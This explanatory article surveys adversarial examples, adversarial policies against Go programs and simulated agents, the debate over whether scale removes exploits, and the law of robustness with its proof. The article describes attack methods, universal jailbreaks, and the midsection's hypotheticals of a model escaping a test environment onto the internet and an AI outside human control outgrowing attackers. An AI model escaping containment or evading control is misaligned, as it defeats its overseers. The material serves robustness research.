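# Whether adversarial vulnerabilities shrink as neural networks grow, and how many parameters robustness is predicted to need

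## Adversarial examples, adversarial policies and what it means for them to shrink

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them step by step so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Networks now classify images, play board games above human level and answer questions in ordinary language. Most do well on typical inputs, but someone who searches for an input that makes them fail will usually find one, often one that no human would get wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards institute NIST, traces the problem back to at least 2004, when researchers fooled the simple classifiers inside spam filters. Research on attacking neural networks began to grow quickly in 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to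 compute such inputs.

Networks have grown enormously since then, and researchers disagree about whether growth removes the weakness. Some of the disagreement is about words, since "less vulnerable" can mean at least three things and "larger" can mean four.

### A panda and a runner

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda to make GoogLeNet, a network that labels photographs, mislabel it. They computed whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's error, then shifted every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increased the error. The amount was about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the picture looks the same to a person. GoogLeNet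 labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reproduces these figures.

Small changes to individual input values can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, and an attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε, the total rises by εmn. This shift grows with n, and a photograph has many thousands of values. Random noise of the same size shifts the total far less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

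The change must alter the model's answer but leave the correct answer the same. It can be visible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, correcting a common misreading. For example, an attacker can add ten meaningless words to the end of a spam email, and the email is still spam.

Games allow a different kind of attack, the adversarial policy. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular opponent blunder, not to play well in general. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained several in a physics simulator. In one game, two humanoid figures start face to face. The runner wins by crossing a finish line and the blocker wins by preventing it. The runner had trained by self-play, against past versions of its opponent, for hundreds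 of millions of time steps, and a normal blocker beat it in 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker trained for 20 million steps and won 86%. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The adversary won through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. When the experimenters hid the blocker's real position from the runner and gave it a fixed, typical position instead, the runner won 99% of episodes against the same adversary, though it did worse against the normal blocker. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time.

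Both attacks are exploits, meaning repeatable ways of making a trained system fail, and the system under attack is the victim. The panda attack makes a small change to an ordinary input, so the attacker must be able to edit the input directly. The blocker could not edit anything, but made legal moves that led the runner into situations unlike the ones it had trained on. This difference matters for the theory because a guarantee about small changes to ordinary inputs covers the panda attack but does not obviously cover the blocker's.

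### Measuring attacks and defences

For images, researchers give the attacker a budget, which limits how far the altered input may be from the original. Some budgets limit the change to any single pixel value, and others limit the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. It is usually much lower than ordinary accuracy, which is the same measure with a budget of zero. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a common budget lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attack-resistant models that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares score between 82% and 94% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and between 27% and 64% under attack.

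Those second figures are upper bounds, because nobody can try every permitted change. Testers run the best attacks they have, and a better attack can only lower the score. Many past defences looked strong until somebody attacked them properly.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack makes the model fail. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) count only the inputs that the model got right before the attack, so that the rate excludes errors the model makes without one. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 30 of those 90, the attack success rate is 33% and the robust accuracy under that attack is 60%.

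The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model, add the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and train the model further. They repeat these steps because each round of training changes the model's weak points. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut a digit classifier's error under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The procedure is meant to minimise the worst error that any permitted change could cause, but the search for that change is approximate, so the result carries no guarantee, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses. For example, after retraining against its adversary, the runner lost to it only about 10% of the time. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the first had before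 the retraining, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

An attack's difficulty also depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute exactly which changes do harm, as in the panda attack. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which was all the adversarial blocker needed. Many attacks fall in between. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, for example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) could run their victim's network on any board position but did not use its weights.

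An attacker with no access to a model can still build an exploit on a similar one and hope that it carries over. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measured how often that works between large image classifiers. Examples made in one step carried over 47% to 59% of the time, compared with 9% to 15% for the most damaging attack tested, which takes many small steps. The attack that does the most damage with full access may therefore be a poor choice for an attacker who has none.

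### Smoothness and the Lipschitz constant

The theoretical case for scale rests on one measure of smoothness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. In symbols, it is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for the length of the change. A small constant means a smooth function.

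Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when an input's score is above a threshold, and its Lipschitz constant L is 10. A change of length d to the input can then move the score by at most 10d. If an input scores 1 above the threshold, no change shorter than 0.1 can flip the answer, however long an attacker searches for one. With several classes, the guaranteed distance is the gap between the two highest scores divided by (√2 × L).

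A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over them moves each by less than half a brightness level. The usual limit of 8 levels per value allows changes with a total length of up to about 1.74. For the guarantee to cover all of these, the classifier with a score of 1 would need a constant of about 0.57 instead of 10.

The Lipschitz constant is meaningful only relative to the size of the classifier's scores, because halving every score halves the constant but leaves the classifier just as fragile. A small constant rules out small exploits, but a large one does not prove that any exist, because the scores may change steeply only far from real data. Brau and colleagues add that a model can be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and that a model with a certificate may be stable around a wrong answer. Every standard feed-forward network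 has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training, and the simple estimate, which multiplies the constants of the layers, is usually much too high. The law of robustness, the main theorem in the debate, relates this constant to the number of parameters.

### Three ways for vulnerability to shrink

In the strongest sense, shrinking vulnerability means that no exploits exist, at least within a stated budget. In a weaker sense, it means that fewer inputs are exploitable, so an attacker who used to succeed on 90 photographs in 100 now succeeds on 20. In a still weaker sense, it means that exploits take more computation, queries, expert time or money to find.

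An attack can become harder to find without the vulnerability shrinking in any other way. Suppose a spam filter lets through any message that ends in one particular string of three lowercase letters. An attacker who can only submit messages needs at most 17,576 tries to find the string. If the string had six letters, the attacker would need up to about 309 million tries, 17,576 times as many. But the exploit would still exist, and once found it would work on every spam message. If the attacker could read the string in the filter's code, the extra letters wouldn't even make the exploit harder to find.

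In theory, a classifier can have adversarial examples that exist but that no realistic attacker can find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) attached to each input a short digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Their classifier rejects inputs whose signature does not match. An attacker could alter an input and swap in a matching signature, which counts as a small change because signatures are short, but finding that signature requires breaking the cryptography. They also proved a version of the result for classifiers that must always answer. In that version, an attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds on about half of all inputs and a realistic attacker on almost none, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The task is artificial, and they left open whether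 anything similar could protect an image classifier.

Ordinary defences can produce a milder form of the same thing by accident. Kurakin and colleagues trained a large image classifier on one-step attacks. This raised its accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to its accuracy on clean pictures. When the attacker took ten small steps within the same budget, accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the undefended network. Almost every picture was still exploitable, but the attacker had to compute ten steps instead of one.

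A single fixed attack can't show whether fewer inputs are exploitable or whether exploits take more effort to find. Only a stronger attack can distinguish the two, so the fall from 89.4% to 17.9% in the digit experiment could be either.

The same ambiguity applies to current language models. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold rise in the time needed to find one for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. A search that finds no exploit, as happened with two of the four models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), sets a lower limit on the effort that kind of attack requires but doesn't establish whether an exploit exists.

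Shrinking in the strongest sense is almost by definition unattainable in complex games. A Go program with no exploits would have to play perfectly, which is computationally infeasible. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how often the adversary wins and how much computation it needs to win.

### Four things called scale

Scale most often means the number of parameters. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) lists it with the amount of training data and training compute as quantities that predict a language model's performance. A fourth quantity is the compute used when the model runs. A Go program can use the same network to examine ten positions or ten million before it moves, and a language model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

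Parameter count, training data and training compute often rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed a model's robustness. Even a careful comparison may separate them only partly. The Pythia language models, often used in such experiments, come in many sizes trained on the same text. This holds the data fixed while the parameters vary, but larger networks need more compute to process each piece of text, so the larger models also used far more training compute. Adversarial training adds still more, because the attacks have to be computed too.

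The law of robustness covers less than people usually mean by "scale". It concerns parameters and data, and more training examples raise the number of parameters that a smooth fit requires. It has no term for training compute or for how long a program computes before it moves.

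## Three views of what scale does to exploits

Much of the argument about scale and exploits took place in two online comment threads. One followed a 2022 essay by Barak and Edelman, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, where exploits came up only in the comments. The other followed a 2023 post by researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. They had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than the best human players.

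Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has long argued that larger networks solve problems that cleverer methods do not, thought that existing networks might be too small to be robust. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who helped to train both the adversarial blocker and the Go adversary, came to think that scale helps mainly by making adversarial training work better, and that it helps attackers too. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2022 essay, thought that adversarial inputs differ so much from training data that size alone would not fix the problem. The Go researchers' account of KataGo's weakness is consistent with Barak's view.

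### Networks may be far too small

The 2022 exchange began with chatbots. To train one, developers often build a model that predicts how people would rate an answer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. Barak pointed out that if the chatbot trains for too long, its predicted ratings keep rising while people like its answers less, because it has learned to exploit the rating model. Branwen replied that adversarial examples had been much worse in GPT-2 than in GPT-3, a similar language model with about a hundred times as many parameters. Barak said that robustness was much harder to achieve than ordinary accuracy and that the problem "does not simply go away on its own with scale". Branwen answered that nobody yet knew whether that was true.

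Branwen pointed first to the many defences researchers had proposed, every one of which, by his account, had been broken within a year or two. He suspected that they failed because a small network may have no robust solution to find. Barak objected that failures on small networks are no evidence that size alone will succeed on large ones. The objection is sound, because the record fits Branwen's explanation but would look the same if networks of every size were fragile.

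Branwen also thought that the measurements supported his view. Few researchers had compared robustness across network sizes, but their results were encouraging. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) interpreted the evidence the same way in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, citing several experiments in which larger networks were much more robust and size helped robustness more than it usually helps ordinary accuracy.

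Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all, by a factor of roughly the number of dimensions in the data. Their proof requires the data to have a property called isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. They showed that size is necessary under their assumptions, but not that training a network of the required size will make it smooth. Branwen's summary of the theory, that much larger networks "will be sufficient (and may be necessary)", is almost the reverse of what they proved.

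Bubeck and Sellke did suggest, though, that larger networks might be robust. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, and nobody had trained a network that labelled them well under attack. They estimated that the networks people had trained for this were far too small, and wrote that robust ones might be missing "simply because we are a couple orders of magnitude off", or a factor of about a hundred. They called this reasoning highly speculative and said it took a few leaps of faith.

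Bubeck (2021) announced the result online in June 2021 and said one sees the estimate by squinting "like a physicist". He described it as the minimum size a network needs to "possibly attain good robust guarantees". When a reader asked whether the Lipschitz constant, a network's steepest slope, was the right notion of robustness, Bubeck said that it wasn't, but that it was a natural stand-in that mathematicians could work with. He added that the law is false for the average slope.

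Branwen's last reason was closer to a hunch. Research on adversarial examples reminded him of other fields in which larger networks had outperformed ingenious methods developed over years.

In 2022 Branwen also declined to count FAR.AI's first Go results because he considered their meaning "in serious doubt". Some Go players had objected that the attack won only because of a scoring rule that computers use and people don't. By the time of the 2023 post, the researchers had found the cyclic attack, in which the adversary surrounds and captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. Branwen accepted this result but did not consider it evidence against his view of scale. He thought KataGo obviously had exploits, since agents trained by trial and error had always had them. He also thought KataGo might be a thousand times too small if Go is about as hard as labelling ImageNet. KataGo's defeat is compatible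 with his view because a network can be very small and still play Go better than any person.

### Exploits that become harder to find

Branwen made a weaker prediction as well. Exploits may never disappear, he wrote, but they may become harder to find as networks grow.

Gleave's account of the Go project gave Branwen an example. After patching KataGo against the scoring trick, the team began to doubt that their adversary would ever beat it. They considered cancelling the training run and kept it going only because they had idle processors. A few days later the adversary's win rate jumped. Branwen contrasted this with attacks on image classifiers, which usually take seconds. The Go adversary was slow to succeed even though it could train indefinitely against an unchanging copy of KataGo.

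This is weak evidence about size, because the team did not repeat the search on much smaller and much larger networks, and KataGo is hard to attack for reasons other than size. Gleave pointed out that an adversary has to beat KataGo's tree search as well as its network, and that a tree search would find the best move if it could run forever.

Branwen thought that rare, well-hidden exploits could still be dangerous. A company might test a model, find it safe and deploy it. If the model then stays the same for months, an attacker can keep trying inputs until one works. An attacker without a copy of the model can use the company's paid service, where the attempts blend in with ordinary users' queries. The model will seem safer than it is until an exploit is found, and one may be enough, for example if it lets the model escape from an isolated test environment onto the internet.

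The company could replace the model often, or run several different models so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but it would then have to make every model safe. Branwen argued that an AI system outside human control would be harder to exploit. It would keep training larger successors, on which old exploits would mostly fail, and attackers would have no fixed copy to practise on. It would therefore have a reason to grow as fast as possible.

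Another commenter doubted that the cyclic attack had been so hard to find, arguing that a hundred good players, each testing one idea a week, could have tried a thousand ways to confuse a Go program in ten weeks. Branwen replied that strong open-source Go programs had been available for about six years, and that many players would have enjoyed finding a trick that beat them, yet none had found this one. He also expected automated searches to find weaknesses that people overlook, just as programmers who feed unusual inputs to old, carefully reviewed software often find many bugs that every reviewer missed. Finding one exploit does little for a defender if there are others, because an attacker needs only one that still works.

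### Adversarial training, and attackers who also grow

The Go experiments made Gleave less optimistic about scale. When he started the project, about half of the people who gave him an opinion thought it extremely unlikely that he would find a serious weakness in a superhuman Go program. The other half thought such weaknesses obviously existed and saw no point in demonstrating one. Gleave thought they very likely existed but didn't know how easy they would be to find, partly because of tree search and partly because image classifiers in earlier research had become less vulnerable after training on more data.

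Afterwards he wrote that he had changed his mind "towards robustness improving less than I'd previously thought with scale", but he did not say that scale does nothing. FAR.AI's experiments also concerned search more than network size, because they mainly tested the adversary against versions of KataGo that examined more or fewer positions before each move.

Gleave (2024), in an October talk titled *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, took seriously the possibility that it would. Some problems in machine learning had resisted more than a decade of research until people simply used more data and computing power, and robustness might be another. He wanted to know whether the first models capable of large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to simple tricks. That depends on how fast robustness improves with scale, not only on whether it improves.

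His evidence came from experiments in which Howe and colleagues attacked language models by adding text to the end of their inputs. Models trained only on ordinary examples gained little robustness from size, and the results varied widely by task. The trend was much clearer with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer attack examples to become robust, and they ended up more robust once they had seen enough. Their robustness also carried over better to attacks that inserted text in the middle of an input instead of at the end. On this view, larger models learn better from adversarial training, but they still need it.

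Attackers can use more compute too. Gleave showed that their success rate rises smoothly and predictably with the compute they use, so he compared how fast compute requirements grow for attackers and defenders. He reported that when a developer doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker also had to roughly double its compute to succeed as often as before.

Doubling compute on both sides keeps the defender at a disadvantage, because the defender starts out using far more. If a defence uses 1,000 units of compute and an attack on it uses 1, doubling both brings them to 2,000 and 2. Gleave added that a larger model is also a more valuable target, which cancels some of the benefit of its being harder to attack. He concluded that attackers still had a large advantage and that scale did not change it much.

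He nevertheless urged the leading developers to use adversarial training, since it was far more efficient than relying on larger models alone. They also have much more compute than a nonprofit like FAR.AI, so they may be able to afford training that looks too expensive to FAR.AI. The more a company spends on building a model, the smaller the percentage that a given amount of adversarial training adds to the cost.

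Gleave expected different kinds of exploits to respond differently. An odd string of characters at the end of a message should stop working after enough adversarial training. Attacks that manipulate a model as one might manipulate a person, such as by having it adopt a persona, could get worse as models become more capable. More capable models pick up more of the accidental patterns in their training data, which attackers can exploit.

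The importance of these exploits also depends on how easily developers can repair the damage. A commenter on the 2023 post argued that exploits of the rating models that help to train chatbots are mostly a nuisance. When the chatbot finds an exploit, people give the resulting answers low ratings, the rating model learns from those ratings, and the cycle starts again. On this view, developers only need more human ratings. Gleave largely agreed about the ordinary case, but he thought the number of extra ratings might grow exponentially, whereas a robust rating model would need only steady growth. The repair also fails when answers become too complex for people to tell that an exploit has occurred.

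### Situations that training does not cover

Barak based his reply to Branwen on a distinction between two ways inputs can differ from training data. In a natural distribution shift, they differ because the world varies, as when a classifier trained on one collection of photographs has to label another. In an adversarial shift, somebody has chosen the inputs because the model gets them wrong.

Barak pointed to published comparisons of many image classifiers. In general, the more accurate a classifier is on a standard test, the more accurate it is on naturally shifted photographs. Models trained on more data did better on the shifted photographs than this regular trend predicts. The best examples were two versions of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures on the web. They scored about 60% and 63% on the standard test and about 53% and 55% on the shifted photographs. Under adversarial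 changes, most of the models trained on extra data did worse than expected, and adversarial training helped far more than extra data. He concluded that even large networks do poorly under adversarial shifts unless they have had adversarial training.

Barak agreed with Gleave about the remedy but disagreed with Branwen about the cause. Branwen's view implies that a small network lacks the capacity to be robust, whereas on Barak's view a network may have enough capacity and still fail because its training doesn't penalise the failure.

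The Go program KataGo illustrates how a vulnerability could persist as networks grow. KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, so it trained on few positions that neither copy would play towards. Large ring-shaped groups are rare in human games. If they are equally rare in KataGo's own games, misjudging them barely raises its training loss, and training a larger network on the same games would do no more to correct the error.

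One commenter on the 2023 post made the point with a rule that Go players know. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. If two groups are racing to capture each other, and one has 23 such points and the other 22, the group with 23 generally wins. A person can count the points instead of imagining 23 moves ahead. The commenter suspected that strong Go programs might have learned something that gives the right answer nearly all the time, rather than the rules people had assumed they learned.

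Some evidence suggested that the general approach was at fault, not just KataGo. Another commenter set up test positions by hand for three programs built by other teams, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged ring-shaped groups. A team at DeepMind had also found a way to beat a version of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. The FAR.AI researchers considered two different exploits against two different programs to be strong evidence that the method produces vulnerable players.

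Branwen asked how the FAR.AI side knew that the exploits were different. Their main reason was a picture of one finished game in an early version of DeepMind's paper, which didn't look like the capture of a ring. Branwen thought DeepMind's description sounded like the scoring trick that FAR.AI had already patched. If so, the DeepMind result adds little, and the weakness that the other programs share with KataGo is the better evidence.

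But those programs also all used convolutions, network layers that apply the same small filter at every point of the board, so each layer combines information only from nearby points. Branwen suspected that this was the real cause, since recognising a ring requires looking at the whole shape. KataGo's developer had been training it on ring positions, which Branwen compared to squeezing a balloon, where the bulge moves somewhere else. The FAR.AI researchers had tried larger filters without success, but they had trained those networks on old games, so they did not consider the test conclusive.

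They later tested the idea more directly. Their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that Go programs "were never explicitly designed with robustness in mind", so the researchers tried three defences. Two were forms of adversarial training, and the third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. The transformer's defeat counts against convolutions as the whole explanation, though it doesn't establish what the explanation is.

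People also disagreed about what KataGo's defeat showed about its strength. A 2023 forum post was titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs: strong human players beat the strongest AIs*. The FAR.AI researchers preferred to keep the word "superhuman". In their view, a program can outplay every professional in normal games and still do worse than an amateur in certain positions, because skill in ordinary play does not guarantee reliability in the worst case.

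### Where the views part

The participants in these exchanges disagreed about whether the law of robustness applies to real systems, though none disputed the mathematics. Branwen applied an estimate for photographs to Go by assuming the two tasks are about equally hard. Barak thought it unfair to compare parameter counts between language models and models for games or vision. Smoothness may also be the wrong property for Go, since a smooth network's evaluations of ring-shaped groups could all be wrong by a similar amount.

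Even if the law applies everywhere, exploits could survive, because the law gives only the minimum size a robust network needs, and training may not make a network of that size robust. Branwen's stronger prediction also assumes that ordinary training will lead a large enough network to a robust solution. Barak and Gleave saw no good evidence for this, and expected that developers would have to use adversarial training to push networks towards robustness, whatever their size.

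The participants also read the measured trends differently. Barak compared models that had more training data, and he assumed that more data and more parameters have roughly the same effect. Under the law of robustness they have opposite effects, since more data calls for more parameters. His comparisons are therefore a weak test of Branwen's claim. The language-model results are a better test because the models differed greatly in size, and they showed only a small gain from size alone. Branwen could answer that even the largest of those models was too small, but the same answer could be given for models of any size. In 2023, one commenter asked people who expect exploits to disappear to name in advance the systems that will be free of them. The commenter suggested that in 2015 many people would have predicted that attacks on image classifiers would never work against a vastly superhuman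 Go program.

Branwen and Gleave both thought that attackers gain more from compute than defenders do. Gleave's reason was that adversarial training takes more compute than an attack. Branwen's was that a deployed model stays fixed while attackers keep searching, so even a search that needs a great deal of compute may eventually succeed. Neither argument considers how easily an attack can be reused once it has been found. FAR.AI needed a great deal of compute to find the cyclic attack, but Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then beat KataGo repeatedly by himself.

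## The law of robustness and its proof

The theorem behind Branwen's hope for much larger networks began as a conjecture about simple two-layer networks. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) asked how large such a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. A year later, Bubeck and Sellke proved a version that covers almost any kind of network. The core of their proof takes only a few lines.

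### The conjecture

A two-layer network adds up the outputs of k simple units, called neurons:

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

Each neuron multiplies the d input values by d weights, sums the results, adds an offset b and applies a fixed function ψ. The network then multiplies the neuron's output by another weight, a. Each neuron therefore has d + 2 parameters, and a network of k neurons has roughly kd.

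Bubeck and colleagues considered data with no pattern at all. They drew n inputs at random from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and labelled each +1 or −1 by a coin flip. A network can fit such data only by memorising it. Earlier work had shown that about n/d neurons are enough for this, or one neuron for every d points. The conjecture was that any two-layer network that fits the data with k neurons will, with high probability, have a Lipschitz constant of at least

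c√(n/k)

where c is a fixed number. The smallest networks that can memorise the data, with n/d neurons, would then have a constant of order √d. A constant that stays the same however large d becomes would take about n neurons, one for each point. Fitting the data smoothly would thus take a network d times larger than fitting it at all. The three also conjectured that, for some choice of ψ, networks exist that come close to this minimum at every size in between.

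They proved the lower bound when there are about as many points as dimensions. A network with k neurons depends on its input only through k weighted sums, so a change perpendicular to all k weight vectors has no effect on the output. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about √2 apart, but only about k/d of the squared distance lies in the space spanned by those vectors. If the points have opposite labels, the output has to change by 2 over this shorter distance. With 100 dimensions and four neurons, the shorter distance is about a fifth of the full one, so the function must be about five times as steep as one that could use the full distance.

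For larger datasets they had only partial results and some experiments. In one experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 random points in 10 to 5,000 dimensions and recorded the steepest slope at 1,000 new random points. With one neuron per data point, the slope stayed roughly constant as the dimension grew. With 10n/d neurons, it grew in proportion to √d, as the conjecture predicts. These measurements may underestimate the true constant, because 1,000 sampled points can miss the steepest place. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) settled the conjecture for two-layer networks whose weights have limited size.

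### The theorem

Bubeck and Sellke counted parameters instead of neurons and replaced coin-flip labels with ordinary noisy ones. Their theorem concerns n independent examples, each with an input x made of d numbers and a label y between −1 and 1. Let g(x) be the average label for input x, and let z = y − g(x) be the noise, the part of the label that no model can predict from x. The noise level σ² is the average of z². A model that matched g exactly would still have an average squared error of about σ² on the training data, so a model with a lower error must have fitted some of the noise.

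The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The noise level is above zero.
- The model has p parameters of limited size, and a small change to them changes its outputs only a little. The limit may grow as fast as a fixed power of n and d.
- The inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions.

Then, with high probability over the choice of examples, every setting f of the parameters obeys the following rule. If

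(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε

then

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Here Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f, and ε measures how far the error has fallen below the noise level.

For coin-flip labels, the noise level is 1. A perfect fit has zero error, so ε is also 1 and the bound becomes √(nd/p). Shmalo (2026) notes in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that a two-layer network with k neurons has p of order kd. Substituting kd for p gives the conjectured √(n/k).

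The conference version of the theorem had the factor ε, while *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) gives the sharper factor ε/σ. The difference matters when labels are fairly clean. Suppose the noise level is 0.04 and a model fits the data perfectly, so that ε is 0.04 and σ is 0.2. The older bound is 0.04 × √(nd/p) and the sharper one is 0.2 × √(nd/p), five times as high. Because p is under a square root, the sharper bound requires 25 times as many parameters for the same smoothness.

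Consider 10,000 examples with 100 dimensions and coin-flip labels, so that nd is a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is:

| Parameters | Neurons, if the network has two layers | Floor on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many parameters. For a model that answers "yes" whenever its output is above zero, the guaranteed safe distance around a training input with an output of 1 is at most 0.1 with 10,000 parameters. With a million parameters, it could reach 1, about the length of the inputs.

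### Isoperimetry

Isoperimetry is the assumption that makes high dimension matter. A distribution of inputs has it, with constant c, if for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0

P( |f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) )

where E[f] is the average value of f over the distribution. The typical distance of f from its average is therefore at most about L/√d, and much larger distances are extremely rare.

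The first coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 is an example. It can take any value from −1 to 1, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. But the squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. In 100 dimensions, the first coordinate is typically about 0.1 in size, and in 10,000 dimensions about 0.01. A function that varies much more than this from one random point to another must be steeper.

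With c = 1 and 100 dimensions, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by 0.5 or more on fewer than 8 inputs in a million. For a function with L = 5, the right-hand side of the formula is about 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Several standard distributions satisfy the condition with a constant c that does not grow with the dimension, including the Gaussian with variance 1/d in each direction and the uniform distributions on a sphere and on a suitably scaled hypercube. Bubeck and Sellke also list variants, such as a Gaussian with a small independent random shift added to each point. Without the isoperimetry assumption, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) could prove only the weaker bound √(n/p) in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, so the factor d comes from isoperimetry.

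### The proof for coin-flip labels

The 2020 attempts tried to measure the size of the whole set of two-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke instead started with a single function f with Lipschitz constant L, which they fixed before drawing any data. They then asked how likely f is to match the coin-flip labels of n random inputs.

To match all the labels, f must equal +1 at about half of the inputs and −1 at the other half. But by isoperimetry, f is close to its average at most inputs, so it is very unlikely to produce at least one of the two labels at a random input. If the average is zero or less, f must exceed it by at least 1 to reach +1, which has a probability of about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. If the average is above zero, the same holds for reaching −1.

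About n/2 of the examples carry that label. The examples are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the chance that f matches all of them is at most about

exp(−nd/L²)

again ignoring constants. With 10,000 points, 100 dimensions and L = 3, this is about e^(−111,000).

Training, however, does not fix a function in advance. It looks through a vast number of functions for one that matches the data, and even a very unlikely match may turn up if there are enough candidates. Suppose there are N functions to choose from, all with Lipschitz constants of at most L. The chance that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate chances. This is called the union bound, and it gives

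N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

A smooth fit is therefore very unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L².

A network's parameters can take infinitely many values, but most of the differences are too small to matter. If each of p parameters has r meaningfully different values, the network can produce about N = rᵖ distinguishable functions, so log N is about p × log r. The number of parameters can therefore serve as a measure of log N. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines p as log N in its version of the law, which covers classifiers that output only a label.

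Replacing log N with p gives p ≥ nd/L², and rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/p). In the example with L = 3, a network with 10,000 parameters can represent roughly e^(10,000) functions, far too few to offset odds of e^(−111,000). With a million parameters, the number of functions rises to about e^(1,000,000), and the argument no longer rules out a smooth fit.

The logarithms in the theorem come from the factor log r. With 1,000 settings per parameter, log r is about 6.9, which lowers every floor in the table by a factor of about 2.6.

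### The proof for ordinary noisy labels

Real labels are mostly predictable, and real models rarely fit them perfectly. The general proof therefore replaces the condition that f matches every coin flip with the condition that f is correlated with the noise.

Since y = g + z, the training error of f splits into three averages over the examples:

average of (f − y)² = average of (f − g)² − 2 × average of z(f − g) + average of z²

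With enough examples, the average of z² is close to σ², and the average of (f − g)² cannot be negative. So if the total is at most σ² − ε, the middle term must lower it by at least about ε, which means the average of z(f − g) is at least about ε/2.

The function g does not depend on the noise in this sample, so the average of zg is close to zero, and nearly all of the correlation must come from f. Allowing for sampling error, Bubeck and Sellke conclude that the average of zf is at least ε/4. They then subtract the average value of f. Because this value is a constant and the noise in a large sample is likely to average out to nearly zero, subtracting it changes the correlation little. The correlation between the noise and f's deviations from its average is therefore still at least ε/8.

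For a function chosen before the data, such a correlation would be a remarkable coincidence. By isoperimetry the ups and downs are typically about L/√d. The noise is never larger than 2 and is as likely to push the product up as down, in the sense that its average is zero at every input. The average of n such products is therefore typically about L/√(nd), and the chance that it reaches ε is about

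exp(−ε²nd/L²)

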